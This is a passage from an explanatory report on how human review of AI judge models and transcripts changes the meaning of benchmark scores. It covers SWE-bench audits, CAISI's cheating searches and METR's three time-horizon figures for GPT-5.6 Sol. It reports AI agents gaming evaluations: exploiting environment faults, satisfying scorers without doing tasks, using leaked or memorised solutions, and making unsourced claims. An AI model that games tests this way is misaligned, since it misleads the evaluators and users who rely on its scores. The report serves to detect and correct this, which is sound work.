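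The Evalet and ExCritique studies counted objections but did not check them against known errors. A reviewer who raises one more objection in ten minutes may have found another real mistake or may have rejected a correct verdict, as many of Beck and colleagues' participants did. Everyone in these studies saw automated scores of some kind, so the studies compare ways of showing a verdict and provide little evidence about the effect of hiding it.

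### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran the most direct comparison of what a reviewer should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people recruited through Prolific checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The reference set was 1,918 sentences with careful human labels. A separate AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict.

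The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the checker's 60.5%. Sending only those 280 to people and keeping the checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This division of labour also means that more than half of the checker's mistakes would never reach a person. Based on these percentages, it got about 111 of the 280 uncertain sentences wrong and about 125 of the 1,638 confident ones, which nobody would review.

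The researchers then tested ten kinds of help, each with a separate group, by showing or hiding the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. People relied too much on the checker when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. When they saw only search results and quotations, they benefited where the checker was right and were not misled where it was wrong. This help raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, with about 38 more sentences judged correctly than without it.

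As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that suggested an answer made them less accurate. A single-session experiment would not have shown this, which matters because a company's reviewers do the same work for months.

For the kettle shop, this would mean showing the reviewer the assistant's reply beside the rule on faulty goods, without the judge model's score. She would still depend on software to find the right rule. Jain and colleagues' participants could search the web themselves, so a poor selection of quotations did less harm than it might in a tool that makes it awkward to look further.

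A written critique reveals more of the machine's verdict than a quotation does. Jain and colleagues summarise results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out flaws in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also cite a review which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. A critique may still be worth showing when the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as what the shop promised a customer on the phone.

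### Remedies and the evidence for them

Designers have at least four ways to limit a verdict's influence. They protect different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | What it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then see the verdict | The reviewer's first opinion | Earlier experiments on AI advice, which Jain and colleagues cite, found less over-reliance |
| Label a random sample blind | The estimate of the judge model's errors | Schroeder and colleagues measured the distortion it avoids |
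| See evidence without a verdict | The reviewer's own reading | Jain and colleagues found a gain that faded with practice |
| Record every override and its reason | The history of disagreements | No test here of whether it helps people catch errors |

Labelling before seeing the judge model's verdict takes the most time, because the reviewer must judge every reply herself, but it also produces the most information. Her first label can go into the validation set, and her second, made after she sees the verdict, can go into the shop's records. Comparing the two labels shows how often the verdict changed her mind and, where the right answer is known, whether the change was for the better.

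Researchers already often have people rate samples without seeing the judge model's scores, and the level of agreement varies widely. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people rated a model's reasoning about 170 events this way, and over 94% of their ratings were within one point of the judge's on a five-point scale. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people also scored work from three tasks blind. Their average correlated with the judge's scores at 0.575 for generating images, but only at 0.171 for writing outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. If those raters had seen the judge's scores first, the two weak correlations might have looked much stronger.

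A team can keep the blind sample fairly small. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having the judge model score every output and people rate only some of them, and derives how many model and human ratings a study needs. People should rate more of the kinds of output where the judge model's ratings predict theirs poorly.

Inspect Scout and Docent can both store a reviewer's labels, but a list of overrides alone is hard to interpret. If a reviewer changes 5 of 500 verdicts, the judge model may be very accurate, or she may have stopped reading. Mixing in some verdicts known to be wrong could help show which. If she catches 4 of 10 planted errors, her 5 overrides suggest the 500 verdicts contained about 12 errors, assuming the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

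Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software for grading students or selecting job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the law calls automation bias. The rule would not normally cover a judge model that a shop uses to test its returns assistant. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the duty, which now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the participants who read "Suggested tags from AI" knew where the tags came from and still adopted most of them.

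### A trial with planted errors

Settling the dispute requires measuring how many wrong verdicts people catch, how many right ones they overturn, and how both numbers change with what they see. None of these studies measured all three for verdicts on a language model's outputs. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used part of the necessary design. In it, 19 students rated a current model's answers to mathematics problems, some with the answer alone and some with the model's justification as well. The purpose was to find out whether judge models could stand in for human raters.

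A fuller trial would use a current judge model and reviewers who do this work for a living. As in the proposed test of decomposed judgements, blind labels from experts would show the team which verdicts were wrong. The team would then assign reviewers at random to one of five screens:

- the output alone
- the output and the verdict
- the output, the verdict and the reasons for it
- the output and the relevant evidence, without a verdict
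- the output alone until the reviewer has entered a label, and then the verdict

About one in ten of the machine's verdicts should be wrong. Beck and colleagues' participants met errors on four or seven screens out of ten, and reviewers who see that many may read more suspiciously than they would at work. The outputs should include plain matters such as time limits as well as courtesy and tone, with separate results for each.

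The team would need about 356 decisions on wrong verdicts per screen, and so about 3,560 decisions per screen overall, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, at the 5% significance level. At the 54 seconds per excerpt that Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted participants took, that is about 54 hours of work per screen. In practice the team would need somewhat more decisions, because those made by the same person tend to be similar. The team should then repeat the trial with the same reviewers a few weeks later, since the help that worked best for Jain and colleagues' participants stopped working once they had practised.

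## When review changed the meaning of a score

Careful review takes many hours, so teams will want to know how often it changes their conclusions. Most of the evidence comes from published cases in which people examined a score, usually from a test of agents, and found that it did not mean what they had assumed.

### Agents that passed without doing the task

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge model, to search 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

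Kapoor and colleagues made their most serious discovery in TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The benchmark comes with an agent program that puts worked examples in the model's prompt, and they found in their search that some of these examples were questions from the test itself. They could not have found this from the accuracy figures alone. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this program, and they discarded all the results because nobody could tell how much the examples had helped.

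On AssistantBench, whose questions require a web search, the scores stayed the same but became weaker evidence of ability. The judge model flagged instruction violations in 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. For example, an agent might name the closest bar and claim that it has wheelchair access without checking any source. People examined 49 flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. They did not check unflagged runs, so the true number of violations may be higher.

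Other faults lower scores, as refusals may have done in the Cybench runs that Dubois and colleagues examined. Kapoor and colleagues' agents met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser, in 40% to 56% of failed runs on three benchmarks. The researchers do not know how many of these runs would otherwise have succeeded, because they could not afford to remove each obstacle and resume the run from that point.

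In one later case, a correction changed the conclusion about a whole benchmark. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in the coding program Claude Code than in the leaderboard's own agent program, especially after people rescored some answers by hand and fixed grading errors. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

CAISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had passed a task in a way its designers did not intend. Some had obtained information that gave away the solution, and others had satisfied the automated scorer without doing what the task asked. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes how three judge models read each transcript with a rubric written for the task's benchmark and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

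Unintended passes made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the shares were 0.1% for leaked solutions and 0.2% for satisfying the scorer. CAISI describes successful cheating as "relatively rare" on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

A small average can hide a larger effect on one model. All five cases behind the 0.2% came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its score was one percentage point too high. The other four models' scores were unaffected. Reporting unintended passes as a share of all runs can also understate the problem. If a model passed 20% of its runs, and 4.8% of all its runs were unintended passes, almost a quarter of its passes would be unintended.

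*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that, as a result, CAISI clarified the rules it gave to agents and restricted internet access. Some of the old rules had been too loose, and one had forbidden research that CAISI considered reasonable. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the judge models. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when rule-breaking is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common.

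### Two audits of coding tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that developers reported and resolved in an open-source project. A model receives the report and the code, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repaired code passes every hidden test. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each one, and kept 500. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the models or in the tests.

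OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the problems (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name not mentioned in the problem. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.

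The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct repairs cause such failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Those probably include fewer tests that reject correct repairs, because o3 passed them consistently, but they could still include tests that accept bad repairs, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

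A random sample of the other 362 would fill this gap. Suppose engineers reviewed 60 of them and found 3 flawed. That would suggest about 18 flawed problems among the 362, for a total of about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. The 95% interval would run from about 18% to 26%.

The audit also changed how people should read the best score. If no model could legitimately solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% would have little room to improve. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. All the models it probed from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which had evidently been in their training data. A model could therefore pass a problem from memory or fail one because of a bad test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified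 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis.

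| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro: agents and researcher | SWE-bench Pro: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken lies between the two figures in the last row. Its denominator is the whole benchmark, so it is not comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It also assumes the 445 tasks that passed the filter are sound, although nobody reviewed them closely.

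A broken task can make a score too high or too low. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must pass at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must pass at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. That gap accounts for most of the difference between the two reviews' totals of broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro but gave no corrected scores for the models in its announcement.

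An outsider's blog post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had warned about lenient tests months earlier, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. It describes an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. One problem required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a range lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. By mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis had also dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

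Even a repair that passes sound tests may not be good enough to use. METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR mixed in human-written repairs as a baseline, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, and adjusted its estimate for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

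A model that scores 60% might therefore produce acceptable repairs for only about 30% of problems on the first attempt. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit on ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback. The repairs also came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's audit, since the same tests can reject correct repairs to some problems and accept poor repairs to others.

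### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reviewers may agree on what happened in a run and still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

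METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

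A simpler, invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. A model attempts tasks of three lengths, ten times each:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if discarded | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
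| 16 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at 4 hours. If the testers discard the cheating runs, it falls to 50% between 4 and 16 hours, at about 8. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 70% on the longest tasks, so the testers have to extend the trend beyond their data. The rate falls by 10 points each time task length quadruples, which puts the 50% point at 256 hours, far longer than any task in the example. METR likewise says that 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure.

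Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in its honest runs. It also removes most of the evidence about long tasks, where the model in the example cheated most. If the model had cheated in all ten of the 16-hour runs, the testers would have had no data beyond 4 hours. METR had this problem with several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

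Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that honest attempts would all have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that honest attempts would all have succeeded. The two estimates are therefore rough lower and upper limits on what the model could do honestly, if METR identified the cheating correctly. If it missed some, even the lower estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high. The upper limit is at least 24 times the lower one, while the interval around the usual estimate spans a factor of eight, so the scoring rule made more difference than the uncertainty in that estimate.

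METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. According to Transformer, the model would have looked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 if METR had published only its usual figure. Readers would then not have known how much that ranking depended on a scoring rule.

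With all three figures, readers can choose the one that suits their question. An employer who wants work done within the rules has reason to use the lowest. Someone who wants to know what the model might achieve by any means cannot rule out a much higher figure. But readers would need the transcripts to check whether METR labelled the right runs as cheating.

### Reviews that left scores nearly unchanged

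Some reviews find little that changes a benchmark's results. CAISI's review of Cybench and SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example because it searched large sets of ordinary transcripts and found that unintended passes had barely affected the average scores. Dixit and Hosseini's regrading of HealthBench Professional left the ranking of the models unchanged.

On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes another small correction. It leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its computers and has amended the tests for one other. It expects this to have a negligible effect on scores. If a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, leaving out 16 could move its score from 80% to between 79.3% and 82.6%, depending on how many of the 16 it had solved. That could matter in a close ranking but would not change a broad judgement of the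 model's ability.

Each of these reviews checked for only some of the possible problems, so a score that held up under one could still be wrong for a reason another would find. CAISI looked for unintended passes, so its low figures for SWE-bench Verified do not contradict OpenAI's finding that many of the tests reject correct repairs.

### Selection, access and independence

Counting the published cases would overstate how often review changes a conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues had a reason to write about the leaked test questions, but a team that reads 50 transcripts and finds nothing unusual may never mention it. OpenAI also chose its 138 problems because something seemed wrong with them, and METR published three figures because of an unusually high rate of cheating.

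The reviewers with the best access are often not the most independent. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's reasoning and see that the model recalled details of a later version of the software. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, on which its own models compete. A finding that the tests reject correct repairs suggests that its models are better than their scores indicate, although OpenAI also published evidence that the models had been trained on some of the problems.

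METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

Open materials let people without special access check a result. The outside audit of SWE-bench Pro used public tasks. Kapoor and colleagues received free use of OpenAI's models for their project, but they have published their transcripts, so other researchers can repeat their searches. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. This difference affects whether their scores are comparable.

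### How to establish a rate

A team that knows how often review changes a conclusion can decide how much to spend on it. Suppose the kettle shop is choosing between two assistants, and a day of reading transcripts costs $300. If choosing the worse assistant would cost $6,000, the review is worth paying for when it has more than a 5% chance of correcting a wrong choice. The published cases cannot establish whether the real chance is above 5%. They do support reading a few transcripts before paying for a large evaluation, since a trial run could have exposed the leaked questions in TAU-bench before Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000.

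To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose evaluations before anyone knew whether they contained a fault. They could list every result that a group of leaderboards and companies published in a year and draw 50 at random. They would draw no more than one from each benchmark, since a faulty test affects the score of every model tested on it. For each result, they would record the original score and conclusion and decide in advance what would count as a change, such as a reversed ranking or a withdrawn claim.

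Reviewers with no stake in the result would then read random samples of passes and failures and also check the tests. They would need full transcripts and enough information to rerun the scoring. A second group should repeat some of the reviews, because the engineers and the agents judged different numbers of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. The researchers would publish every outcome, even when the score didn't change, and the hours each review took.

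If 10 of the 50 conclusions changed, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. If none changed, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Organisations that already review transcripts could start collecting this data now. The UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute increasingly adds transcript analysis to its results. If it and other evaluators recorded the score before and after every review, they would also know how many reviews changed nothing.
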